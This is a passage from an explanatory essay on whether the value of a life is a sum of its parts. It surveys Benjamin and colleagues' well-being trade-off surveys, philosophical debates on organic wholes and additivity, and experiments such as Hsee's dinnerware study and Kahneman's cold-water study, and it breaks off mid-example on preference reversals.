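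In theory, the components must not overlap, or some things would be counted twice. The list must also be complete, or a person's life could get worse without changing the sum. These requirements conflict, since each added component makes overlap more likely. The team preferred a long list, and theirs included similar components, such as how satisfied people are with their lives, how much they like their lives and how much they enjoy them.

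About 4,600 Americans then made hypothetical choices. Each choice was between two options that differed on two to six attributes over the next four years, with everything else the same. A table showed which option was "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher on each attribute. Respondents answered on a six-step scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other, and they could not say that they were indifferent. Because a computer had picked the attributes and their ratings at random, the team could estimate how far each attribute moved the answers. Here are some of the results for personal choices:

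| Attribute | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| The overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 |
| Your health | 0.42 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 |
| Your financial security | 0.34 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 |
| Your rating of your life on a ladder from worst to best possible | 0.09 |
| Your social status | −0.06 |
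| Your power over other people | −0.09 |

A coefficient of 0.46 means that switching the attribute from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other moved the average answer by 46% of the scale's length.

A small change in a question's wording can make a large difference to its weight. Life satisfaction and the ladder are both standard ways of asking how good someone's life is overall, yet the coefficient for life satisfaction is more than three times the ladder's. The team had expected the ladder to rank high, and suggested that respondents may have read it as a question about their position relative to other people.

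The survey also asked people to vote on national policies that would affect everyone. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the largest coefficient in these votes, 0.39. For the 108 attributes that appeared in both kinds of choice, the two sets of coefficients had a correlation of 0.81, so people mostly valued the same things for the nation as for themselves.

### A survey with numbers

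Because "slightly higher" is vague, Benjamin and colleagues used numbers in the later survey. They also tied each choice to the respondent's own situation. They recruited people in 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and reported results for 126 attributes chosen from a list of more than 2,000.

Respondents first rated three attributes of their lives over the past year, from 0 (lowest possible) to 100 (highest possible). They then made six choices between changes in these attributes, starting from the levels they had just reported. One choice might be between raising one attribute from 58 to 62 and raising another from 70 to 77. Each change was a random size from 1 to 8 points, and around half of the choices were between two losses. Each option changed a single attribute over the next year and left everything else as it had been, according to the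 instructions in the web appendix of Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2026).

The main results come from 896 people who answered questions about all 126 attributes. Together they made 574,282 choices, or about 640 each.

The analysis applies the first-order argument directly. A respondent should choose the change in attribute 1 over the change in attribute 2 when

M₁Δw₁ > M₂Δw₂

If someone finds 3 points of one attribute exactly as good as 6 points of another, the first has twice the marginal utility of the second. Writing m for the logarithm of M, and adding a random error e because people are not perfectly consistent, gives the estimating equation:

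m₁ − m₂ + ln(Δw₁/Δw₂) + e > 0

The errors follow a bell curve that is wider for respondents whose choices are less consistent, so those respondents affect the results less. The model also allows marginal utilities to vary from person to person around a typical value for each attribute.

Choices between attributes show only the ratios of their marginal utilities, so the economists set the average of the typical logarithms to zero. An "average" attribute therefore has a marginal utility equal to the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean when values differ widely. For three attributes with marginal utilities of ¼, 1 and 4, the geometric mean is 1 and the ordinary mean is 1.75.

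On this scale, the marginal utility of "your children's health" is about 67 among parents. The other leading family attributes reach 10 to 20. Life satisfaction is about 2, and the other standard measures of well-being are between 1.6 and 2. Status, social virtues such as generosity, and national public goods are near the bottom.

In a conference talk on the same survey, Benjamin and colleagues listed the ten highest-ranked attributes. Children's health is first, followed by the health of one's partner, the health of one's parents and siblings, the survival of the people who have mattered most in one's life, and one's children being able to live happy lives. The other five concern the family's well-being or the ability to protect loved ones.

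The economists also had software group the attributes by the meaning of their descriptions, which gave averages for whole areas of life:

| Group | Average relative marginal utility |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

(These are probably geometric averages too. With 17 attributes in the family group, children's health alone would bring an ordinary average to almost 4.)

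The figures of 67 and 2 come from the May 2025 version. Its abstract began with 3,358 respondents and over a million choices, but a revised abstract, online by June 2026, mentions only the sample of 896 people. In the revision, Benjamin and colleagues report a range of estimates instead of a single set. They conclude that people value family, money and health most, "not necessarily in this order", and describe happiness and life satisfaction as important, though less so at the margin than family, health and financial security.

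Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2015), in *Would You Choose to be Happy?*, studied how nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States trade happiness against income, health and other goods. Benjamin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people will sacrifice happiness for other things.

The low ranking of public goods is weaker evidence about altruism than it looks, because respondents were told to consider only what a public change would mean for themselves and their loved ones. Anyone who found this confusing could imagine moving with their family to one of two copies of the Earth, both of which would go on existing whatever they chose. A respondent who cared deeply about fair courts for strangers therefore had no reason to show it in their answers. Benjamin and colleagues nonetheless take the ranking to suggest that altruistic concerns carry little weight against family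 and security.

To check their estimates, the economists asked some respondents more directly how important each attribute was to them. The answers correlated at 0.84 with the logarithms of the marginal utilities. The correlation rose to 0.93 when they asked how much the respondent would give up to get more of the attribute.

An attribute rated one standard deviation higher in importance typically had more than four times the marginal utility. So someone who rates several wants for importance and uses the ratings as weights, as the LessWrong member more or less did with points, may greatly understate the differences between the wants.

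### What a point is worth

Benjamin and colleagues explain why their results need a common unit by comparing a grape with a watermelon. Which is worth more may depend on whether one compares single fruits or a pound of each. Money serves as a common unit for fruit, but not for loneliness or a sense of purpose, so they used one point on the 0–100 scale as their unit and relied on respondents to make points comparable.

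The scales for different components may not cover equal ranges. If zero for children's health means a dying child, that scale covers an enormous range, and a hundredth of it is a large change. Zero for the comfort of one's home cannot be nearly as bad. Part of the gap between two marginal utilities may therefore reflect the range of each scale, just as the weight on rent depends on whether one counts in pounds or hundreds of pounds.

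People also use rating scales differently. For *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 people questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Their ratings still differed substantially. Such differences change the ratios between attributes only if a person stretches some scales more than others. If the person stretches every scale equally, each of their points is worth less, but the ratios stay the same.

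As a check, the economists recalculated the marginal utilities for a change of one standard deviation in each attribute, a measure of how much people's ratings of it vary. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.992. This is good evidence for the order of the attributes but little evidence for the ratios between them. Suppose ratings of children's health had a standard deviation of 10 points and ratings of an average attribute had one of 25. The marginal utility of children's health would then drop from 67 times the average to 27 times, but would still rank first.

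### Overlapping attributes

The top ten includes "the happiness of you and your family" and "the overall well-being of you and your family", which overlap. Benjamin and colleagues reply that their method can still measure each one correctly. If a shop sells one bag with two bananas and four oranges and another with five bananas and one orange, it still makes sense to ask what each bag is worth. But anyone who wants to use the marginal utilities as weights in a sum must first remove the overlap.

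The 2014 work proposed a way to detect overlap between attributes. Researchers would ask people to trade a third attribute, such as health, against a rise in life satisfaction, a rise in how worthwhile their activities feel, and both rises together. If the rises are worth 2 and 1.5 separately but only 2.8 together, the two attributes share something worth 0.7. If the rises were small enough, an interaction could not explain the gap, because interactions are negligible for small changes. The team left this test for later surveys. In the existing data, they dropped the choices that involved broad judgements of life as a whole, and the coefficients of the 94 remaining attributes barely changed.

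Respondents may also struggle to imagine changing one attribute while holding the rest fixed. For example, a child's recovery from an illness is hard to picture without the family becoming happier. A parent who includes the family's relief will give children's health a higher value than they would if they considered it alone, as instructed.

The opposite may happen with life satisfaction. Some respondents may take a one-point rise to mean that their life has improved in many ways, while others may imagine feeling more satisfied with an otherwise unchanged life. If respondents interpret it the first way, a marginal utility of only 2 is strong evidence against using life satisfaction to summarise well-being. If they interpret it the second way, the same figure shows only that people don't care very much about the feeling by itself.

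### Answers that make people look good

In the 2011 survey, social status and power over others had negative coefficients, which implies that people prefer to have less of them. The team suspected that respondents had reported the preferences they would like to have. Few people would say in a survey that they value earning more than their neighbours above their children's health. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, an earlier study of hypothetical choices by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, found that social status helped explain what people chose even after allowing for how happy they expected to be.

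For the later survey, Benjamin and colleagues asked whether someone would downplay wanting each attribute to avoid looking bad. Attributes that people would downplay had lower marginal utilities, and this accounted for 15% of the variation in the logarithms of the marginal utilities. Removing the effect left the attributes' ranking much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The effect is large at the extremes, even though the share is only 15%. The fitted line predicts that the marginal utility of an attribute nobody would hide, such as children's health, is about 15 times that of the attribute people would hide most, having a higher income than those around them. Some of this gap may be real rather than bias, since parents say they care about their children partly because they do. Removing the whole effect would therefore probably overcorrect, as the revised abstract acknowledges.

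None of the choices had real consequences. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lusk and Schroeder (2004) in which people overstated how much they would pay for a beef steak when no money was at stake, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. This gives some reason to trust hypothetical trade-offs, although people have far more practice at choosing steaks than at making the choices in this study.

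### Differences between people

The typical marginal utilities were very similar across large groups. The only clear difference between men and women was that women placed more value on not feeling anxious. Rich and poor respondents did not differ systematically. Parents valued their children and families more than people without children did.

Individuals within these groups differ much more. Respondents agreed most about the standard measures, such as happiness and life satisfaction, but even for these the typical spread was a factor of 1.84 to 2.59. A factor of 2 means that about two thirds of people have a marginal utility between half and twice the typical value. A sum that uses the typical values may therefore fit a particular person badly. The survey also estimates each person's own values, but these estimates depend heavily on other people's answers, because an attribute that appeared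 in only one set of three was part of only four of that person's choices.

Some of the variation reflects what people already have. For many health and financial security attributes, respondents with lower levels had higher marginal utilities. One might hope to estimate a whole component from these differences, using people whose level is 30 to find its slope at 30 and people whose level is 80 to find its slope at 80.

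This comparison is between different people, whose tastes and opportunities may differ. Suppose everyone could obtain excitement and security equally easily, but some people cared more about security. They would arrange their lives to have more of it and might still value an extra point of it more than others do, so marginal utility would appear to rise with the level of security. Marginal utility appears to fall with the level when people have similar tastes but unequal opportunities.

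Benjamin and colleagues tested this explanation by asking respondents whether people who don't want more of an attribute already have plenty of it or don't value it. Marginal utility tended to fall more steeply with the level for attributes where respondents answered that people already have plenty, with a correlation of 0.41. Tracing one person's component would require asking that person again after their circumstances had changed.

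### From 8 points to 67

To explain the figure for children's health, Benjamin and colleagues write that parents value a one-point improvement in it as much as a 67-point improvement in an average attribute. But no respondent considered a change of more than 8 points, and someone who rates an attribute at 50 cannot gain 67 points on a scale that ends at 100.

Even when a rating has room to rise by 67 points, the slope is unlikely to stay the same over that range. Suppose someone rates an attribute at 20 and its component is the square root of the level. Going from 20 to 87 would then be worth only what 43 points would be worth at the initial slope. It is safer to apply the ratio of 67 only to small changes, so that a tenth of a point of children's health is worth 6.7 points of an average attribute.

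That exchange rate is partly an extrapolation. The most lopsided choice in the survey set 1 point of one attribute against 8 of another. Whether children's health is worth 20 or 200 times as much as some attribute, a parent should always choose the single point of children's health. The model can distinguish 20 from 200 only by how often respondents make errors, or through comparisons with attributes of intermediate value. Both methods depend on the assumed shape of the errors.

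The equation also assumes that respondents take full account of the number of points. In the 2011 survey, "slightly higher" had three quarters as much effect on people's choices as "much higher". The team could not tell whether respondents saw little difference between the labels, whether utility flattened out quickly, or whether people mainly noticed which option was better on an attribute and paid less attention to how much better it was.

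If respondents to the later survey also neglected the size of the changes, the estimated ratios are too large. Suppose they gave the term ln(Δw₁/Δw₂) only half the weight it has in the equation. Fitting the equation to their choices would then double every difference between logarithms, and so square every ratio. The order of the attributes would stay the same, but children's health would really be worth about 8 times the average attribute instead of 67, and life satisfaction about 1.4 times instead of 2.

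## Is the value of a life the sum of the values of its parts?

Surveys measure what people want, and people can want things that do not make their lives better. Even if a sum predicted somebody's choices perfectly, the value of their life might not be a sum. Philosophers have debated this for over a century, mainly by imagining pairs of lives or situations and asking which is better.

### Moore's organic wholes

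The modern debate began with the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore warned against assuming that the intrinsic value of a whole equals the sum of the intrinsic values of its parts. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from what it leads to. Moore called a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

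Moore's example is the awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone does not seem to have much value either, because people are aware of dull things all day and most of those experiences have little value. Yet Moore thought that being aware of something beautiful is very good. To use invented numbers, the object and the awareness might each be worth 1, while the two together are worth 20.

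Moore also held that a part keeps the same value when it joins a whole. The object is still worth only 1 when somebody admires it, and the other 18 belongs to the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) writes this as a + b + c, where a and b are the values of the parts and c comes from their combination. The total is again a sum, but c is an interaction because it depends on both parts together.

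Moore applied the idea to punishment too. Wickedness is bad and so is the pain of punishment, but Moore thought the two together could be better than unpunished wickedness. If the wickedness counts −10, the pain −4 and their combination a further +6, adding the punishment raises the total from −10 to −8.

To find the value of a part, Moore imagined a universe containing nothing else and asked whether that universe would be good. One can try this with a beautiful landscape, but it is hard to imagine awareness that isn't of anything. The value of 1 for bare awareness is therefore doubtful, and so is the claim that 18 is left over for the whole.

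### Do the parts change, or does the whole add something?

In 1998 the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished Moore's explanation of such cases from another, in which the parts themselves change value when they come together. Immanuel Kant had held a similar view of happiness, which he thought was good only in a person with a good will.

Malicious pleasure shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose a victim's suffering counts −10 and a bully's enjoyment of it counts +3. The sum is −7, which implies that the bully's enjoyment makes things better. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) describes this as an apparent counterexample to adding. Moore would keep both numbers and add a negative value for the combination, say −5, for a total of −12. On the other explanation, pleasure in someone's suffering is itself bad. If it counts −2 instead of +3, the total is also −12.

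The two explanations can always reach the same totals, so we cannot choose between them by judging which situations are better, but we can ask how people should feel about the parts. If deserved pain turns from bad to good, people should respond to a just punishment with simple joy. If it stays bad, they should feel satisfaction mixed with sorrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as more fitting. Malicious pleasure seems to support the view that a part's value can change, since few people would see any good in the bully's enjoyment, even a good that is outweighed by something bad.

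Jonathan Dancy, known for the view that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, argues in *Are there organic unities?* (2003) that even the intrinsic value of a part varies with context. He bases this on a link between values and reasons. Roughly, if nobody has any reason to want the bully to enjoy the suffering, it is odd to insist that the enjoyment is still good.

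In *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007), Campbell Brown objects that letting values vary with context multiplies them needlessly, and that fixed values fit the link between values and reasons better. Letting values vary also leaves it unclear which part's value changes. If the total is −12, the bully's pleasure could be worth −2 and the suffering −10, or the pleasure could still be worth 3 and the suffering −15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* notes that Dancy's view does not by itself explain why the pleasure becomes bad rather than the pain becoming worse. Moore avoids the question by assigning the extra badness to the combination.

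On Dancy's view, the values that the parts of a life have in context could still add up to the value of the whole. But pleasure could not be scored separately from the rest of the life, as an additive function requires, because its value depends on what the pleasure is about.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

The usual way to find out how much something matters is to change it and hold everything else fixed. Philosophers do this with pairs of imagined cases, and Shelly Kagan calls the result a contrast argument. The best-known one is by James Rachels, who used it in 1975 to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. It goes as follows:

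1. Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die.
2. The cases are exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
3. Smith behaves no worse than Jones.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself, and when a killing is worse than a letting die, something else explains it.

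Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized the move from the third step to the fourth. Rachels needs the premise that if a factor matters at all, changing it alone makes a difference in every pair of cases. That would be true if the moral status of an act were the sum of separate contributions from its features. Killing would then add the same amount of wrongness wherever it occurred, so if it added nothing in the bathroom case, it would add nothing anywhere. Kagan objected that people who argue this way assume the sum without defending it.

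The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two of Kagan's objections. The first is that someone could produce another pair of cases, just as closely matched, in which killing seems far worse than letting die. The same reasoning would then imply that killing is both worse and not worse in itself. Kagan also asks why the features should combine by addition rather than, for example, multiplication.

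Multiplication alone would not refute Rachels, however. Suppose the wrongness of an act is the strength of the victim's claim to live, multiplied by 2 for killing and by 1 for letting die. If the claim is 10, killing scores 20 and letting die scores 10. If the claim is 1, they score 2 and 1. The gap shrinks, but killing is worse in both pairs. A single pair with no gap would still show that the two multipliers were equal. The argument fails only if the victim's claim can be zero, as it might be for an attacker whom a person may kill in self-defence, or if it can be negative.

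Kant's view of happiness gives an example where the sign changes. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes it with four possible lives and gives them illustrative values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Suppose, following Kant, that happiness adds 2 to the value of a virtuous person's life and subtracts 2 from a vicious person's. Someone who compared only virtuous people would wrongly conclude that happiness improves every life, and someone who compared only vicious people would wrongly conclude that it makes every life worse. Many people will reject Kant's view, but they need a reason, and comparing one well-chosen pair of lives doesn't provide one.

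### Lives that improve and lives that decline

The parts of a life can be periods of time, such as days and years, as well as goods like happiness. In 1991 J. David Velleman argued that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total momentary well-being. Suppose we score well-being in four equal periods, and one life scores 2, 4, 6, 8 while another scores 8, 6, 4, 2. Both add up to 20, but many people would choose the first.

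Velleman thought the difference lay in how the events of a life are related. A hardship that somebody learns from, or that makes a later success possible, contributes more to their life than an equal hardship followed by unrelated good luck. (How people remember pain is a separate question, since a memory can misjudge how bad something was.)

One reply in defense of the additive view, which Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman, is that improvement is valuable only for its effects. Someone whose life is getting better has hope, and someone whose life is getting worse has disappointments, so we probably imagine the two lives as having different amounts of well-being. This suspicion is reasonable, but it cannot settle the matter, because Velleman's claim is about lives whose scores already include the hopes and disappointments.

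A simpler reply is that a sum can give different weights to different times. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works out a special case for a person who cares only about their own pleasure. Suppose their preferences over pleasure at different times are strongly separable, and that delaying two streams of pleasure by a day, and putting the same day in front of both, never changes which one they prefer. Then each day's pleasure counts for a fixed multiple of what the same pleasure would count for a day earlier. Economists usually take the multiple to be below 1, so that the future counts for less. But if each period counts 1.1 times as much as the one before, the improving life scores about 24.3 and the declining one about 22.1, so preferring the improving life is compatible with a sum.

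Caring about improvement itself is different. Suppose we score a life by adding up three periods and then adding 2 points each time one period is better than the last:

| First two periods | Total if the third is 5 | Total if the third is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 6 | 17 | 22 |
| 7, then 4 | 18 | 21 |

Whether it is better to start with 4 and 6 or with 7 and 4 now depends on how the life ends. No set of weights for the three periods can reproduce this, because in a weighted sum the same ending adds the same amount to both totals. So Velleman's followers need judgements like these to refute the sum, and the judgement that an improving life is better than its mirror image is not enough.

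Variety is a cleaner test of whether the value of a life is a sum. Roderick Chisholm and Noah Lemos claim that a life of suitably different days is better than one spent doing the same thing every day, even if both lives have the same number of days and all the days are equally good. Giving different dates different weights cannot explain this, because every day has the same score in both lives. If they are right, the value of a life is not a sum over its days, even a weighted one. Feldman replies that monotony causes boredom. His reply seems stronger here than in Velleman's case, because it takes some effort to imagine a person who does the same thing for 25,000 days and enjoys the last as much as the first.

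### Redescribing the parts

Another reply accepts all these judgements but describes the parts differently. The economist and philosopher John Broome developed it in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Fairness seems to be a problem for adding up the good of different people, because fairness depends on how they compare with one another. Broome answered that unfair treatment harms the person who receives it, so the harm belongs in that person's own score, and the scores can then be added.

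The same treatment works for time. If a success is worth 8 by itself and 10 after years of struggle, we can count "success" and "success after struggle" as two different goods, and the value of the whole is again the sum of the values of its parts. The treatment also works for the bully. Heathwood describes a version that draws on Michael Zimmerman, in which being pleased is by itself too indefinite to have value. Only being pleased about something in particular has value, and being pleased about someone's suffering may simply be bad.

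Redescription can make a sum trivial, however, just as it could with lists of attributes. Brown proves that for any finite set of possible lives and any values one gives them, there are parts whose values add up correctly. For the four lives in Kant's example, Brown's formula gives these parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not being both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| Not being both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
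| Not being both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not being both vicious and happy | 4 |

Someone virtuous and happy has the last three parts, whose values add up to 6. Someone vicious and happy has the first three, whose values add up to 0. The sums for the other two lives are also correct. But nobody would have thought of these parts or their values without first knowing the values of the four lives.

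Brown attributes the problem to incomplete parts, which cannot exist by themselves. No life could consist only of "not being both vicious and happy", because a real person must also be virtuous or vicious, and happy or unhappy. Brown argues that the values of incomplete parts do not matter for any practical purpose. Complete parts can exist by themselves, so we can judge each one separately and ask whether their values add up to the value of the whole. Half of a painting, for example, can hang on a wall without the other half. If the painting is good because its two halves contrast, and neither half contains any contrast, then the painting's value is not the sum of the values of its halves.

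One might object to calculating the values of the parts backwards from the value of the whole, because the parts are supposed to explain why the whole is good. Brown replies that requiring the parts to explain this is a stronger claim than additivity, and implausible, since the smallest parts contain the least information. That is true of the parts in the table, but people who list the goods in a life usually do mean the stronger claim. They think a life is better because it contains friendship, and they would not be satisfied with numbers that merely add up to the right totals.

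To keep his account from becoming empty, Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one to the other. "Success after struggle" probably passes this test, but "success on a Tuesday" does not. The test rules out arbitrary distinctions, but it doesn't decide between Broome and Moore, because Moore could agree that success after struggle is better and put the extra 2 points in c.

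It is better to test the new description on cases that nobody used to construct it. In Kant's example, we could start from 2 and add 2 for virtue, 2 for deserved happiness and −2 for undeserved happiness. This gives the right totals, but it uses four numbers to describe four lives, so it doesn't simplify anything. If deserved happiness turned out to be worth the same whether a life was rich or poor, long or short, it would belong on the list of components.

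### Friendship, knowledge and pleasure

Suppose somebody thinks that a good life contains friendship, knowledge and pleasure. On the simplest view, the value of a life is the sum of the values of these components. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, describes a standard objection to this view, which is that it implies enough mindless pleasure, such as eating chocolate or rolling in mud, could make up for having no knowledge at all, and enough knowledge could make up for having no pleasure.

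Like the objection about money, this one can be answered by letting each component level off as the amount of the good increases. If pleasure and knowledge can each contribute at most 10, a life of endless pleasure and no knowledge scores at most 10, less than the 12 for a life that scores 6 on each. Hurka considers a different solution, an interaction that makes a good worth more when a person has little of it relative to the others, so that knowledge is worth more to someone with plenty of pleasure.

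Moore's own list of goods looks odd if the value of a life is the sum of the values of its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two great goods in *Principia Ethica* are personal love and the appreciation of beauty. Pleasure has little value by itself, and knowledge has little or none. But a person cannot appreciate real beauty without knowing that it is there, so knowledge is necessary for one of the two great goods. Anyone who scored each item in isolation would leave out knowledge and so lose most of the value of art.

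Love also shows what can go wrong when we break a good into parts. Moore took it to consist mainly of admiring another person's good qualities. If that were all, people should transfer their affection whenever they met someone with slightly better qualities. Most people think friendship involves an attachment to a particular person, which a list of that person's qualities leaves out.

On Dancy's view, the items on the list cannot have fixed weights. Knowledge might improve one life and do nothing for another, and we could tell which only by looking at each life as a whole. The list would still be useful as a reminder of things that often matter.

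Many philosophers have defended a view between Moore's and a plain sum. In 1984 Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge, love and rational activity may have little or no value to a person who takes no pleasure in them, and that pleasure in other kinds of things may have no value either. On this view, the good consists of having these things and taking pleasure in them. Susan Wolf says much the same about meaning in life, and Kagan about well-being, identifying it with enjoying things worth enjoying.

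Hurka points out that having both at once is not enough. Someone who enjoys eating chocolate while reading poetry they don't enjoy lacks the combination these philosophers want, because the pleasure has to be in the poetry. So the second part of the whole is a fitting attitude towards something good, and Hurka argues that this attitude may be valuable by itself.

Hurka tests this by taking the parts separately. Suppose Picasso had painted only for money, with no interest in painting as such, but had plenty of pleasure from other things. Hurka thinks this life would still be considerably better than one in which Picasso earned the same money by counting blades of grass. Aristotle is an example of the other part. He presumably enjoyed what he took to be his knowledge of the laws of motion, and although most of it was false, Hurka thinks the pleasure was still significantly good. If great painting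 is good without the right attitude, and the right attitude is good without the knowledge, a plain sum may explain most of what Parfit wanted to explain.

These are contrast arguments, so Kagan's warning applies to them. If Hurka is right about Picasso, painting has value in at least one life without love of the art, which refutes the view that painting has value only when combined with that love. This does not show that painting adds the same amount to every life. Hurka accepts this and leaves open whether the combination of painting and love of the art has some extra value.

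Hurka's sum also depends on a redescription, since it counts "pleasure in knowledge" and not just "pleasure". But we can test this redescription because Aristotle had the pleasure without the knowledge, so we can judge the value of that pleasure separately and then check whether the total is right. Friendship is harder to separate into parts. A person can enjoy a friendship that the other is only faking, so the pleasure can exist without the friendship. But two people who feel no affection for each other are not friends, so we can't value the friendship apart from the affection and add that value to the sum.

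## Do people choose as if they maximised a utility function?

Economists can stay out of the argument about what makes a life good, because they mostly claim only that people choose as if they gave every option a number and picked the option with the highest number. Psychologists and economists have found many choices that do not fit this description. Some conflict only with the assumption that the values of components add up, so a utility function with interactions between components could still account for them. Others conflict with any stable utility function, because people rank the same two options differently depending on how the question is asked.

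### Paying less for more

If an option's value is the sum of its components, adding something good to it makes it better. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) tested this by asking 104 American students to imagine a clearance sale of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces. Students who saw only one of the sets offered an average of $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger.

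Averaging the values of the pieces would produce this result. If an intact piece is worth 10 and a broken one nothing, the smaller set totals 240 and the larger 310, but the average piece is worth 10 in the smaller set and 7.75 in the larger. Average quality is a possible utility function, but a strange one, because someone who had it would refuse seven extra good pieces if some broken ones came with them. A sum could also fit the prices if broken pieces had negative value because of the trouble of throwing them away.

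A third group saw the two sets side by side and offered $32.03 for the larger and $29.70 for the smaller, which contradicts both explanations. No fixed function of the dinnerware can rank the sets in both orders. But the conflict is between different groups of students, and Hsee points out that those who saw one set did not know about the other, so none of them knowingly preferred less. Few people know whether 31 usable pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that nine broken pieces are bad. The students may all have had the same values, and those who saw only one set may have priced it badly because they had nothing to compare it with.

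In 2002 the economist John List ran a similar test at a market for sports cards, where people bid their own money. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* (Alevy, List and Adamowicz, 2010) reports his results alongside those of a second experiment. One lot was ten baseball cards with a list price of about $15. The other was the same ten cards plus three in poor condition, which raised the list price to about $18. The organisers drew one bid at random and sold a lot at that price to everyone who had bid more. People's bids therefore affected whether they bought but not what they paid, so they had no reason to bid anything other than what the cards were worth to them.

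In 2002 the cards carried grades from an independent expert. In the second experiment the organisers removed the grades. These were the average bids:

| Bidders | 10 cards, seen alone | 13 cards, seen alone | 10 cards, seen beside the 13 | 13 cards, seen beside the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visitors, graded cards | $4.86 | $3.06 | $3.72 | $4.52 |
| Ordinary visitors, ungraded cards | $4.05 | $1.82 | $2.89 | $3.32 |
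| Dealers, graded cards | $3.20 | $2.70 | $3.09 | $3.45 |
| Dealers, ungraded cards | $3.52 | $3.36 | $3.21 | $3.48 |

Visitors who saw only the larger lot of ungraded cards bid less than half as much as those who saw only the smaller. Yet 42 of the 45 visitors who could choose either lot took the larger one, so they did not dislike the extra cards. The poor cards may have made bidders doubt the quality of the other ten, which could explain why the gap in bids grew when the cards were ungraded. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was already large when every card had a grade.

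Dealers showed little of the effect. This fits Hsee's explanation, because dealers know what ten cards are worth without a second lot to compare them with. It also suggests that people come closest to having stable values for things they trade every day, so the value they place on honesty or freedom may be harder to measure.

For public goods, the extra part made little difference when people saw only one offer. Alevy and colleagues asked people to pay $50 or $100 towards cleaning up 500 acres of wetland, or $50 towards preserving 500 acres of farmland. Some saw a larger offer that added 50 acres, partly cleaned or preserved for only five years. Among people who saw one offer, 62% of those shown the smaller agreed to pay, compared with 58% of those shown the larger, a difference that could easily be chance. When people saw both, 49% chose the larger, 26% the smaller and the rest neither.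 Benjamin and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey of well-being by always showing people two changes side by side.

Gift cards and other means of payment are a simpler case than crockery, because people can ignore the uses they do not want. A card that works in two shops should be worth at least as much as one that works only in the better shop. *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on …* (Spiller and Ariely, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,205 people in which adding less attractive uses lowered the value people put on a means of payment. Spiller and Ariely had registered their plans in advance, which makes a chance result less likely.

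### Choosing more pain

If the badness of an unpleasant experience is the sum of the badness of its moments, adding more pain at the end always makes it worse. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. On another trial the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed it to about 15 °C, which still hurts, but less. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

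On average, the students judged correctly which trial had been longer, so losing track of time does not explain why they chose it. Their judgements of duration were almost unrelated to their choices. They also remembered the longer trial as less uncomfortable overall, which cannot be right, since it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, five chose the longer trial and six the shorter. In a repeat with 37 people, 24 chose the longer trial.

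Kahneman and colleagues explain this by their earlier finding that people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. In one study, people read ratings of someone's discomfort taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. Adding up the ratings gives 15 and 19, which would make the second series worse, but averaging the worst and last ratings gives 8 and 6, which matches people's judgement. Across all the series, the worst and last ratings explained 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and the length of the experience explained only another 3%.

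The rule is a fixed function, so the students could have been maximising a utility function, but not one that adds up the pain of each moment. Kahneman and colleagues nevertheless call the choice a mistake. They doubt that the students, after 60 seconds in the cold water, would have chosen another 30 seconds of milder pain over a dry towel. The experiment did not offer that choice, but if they are right, people choose differently during an experience than when they remember it, and no single function of the pain fits both choices.

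### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The evidence against any stable utility function is stronger when the same person ranks the same two options both ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

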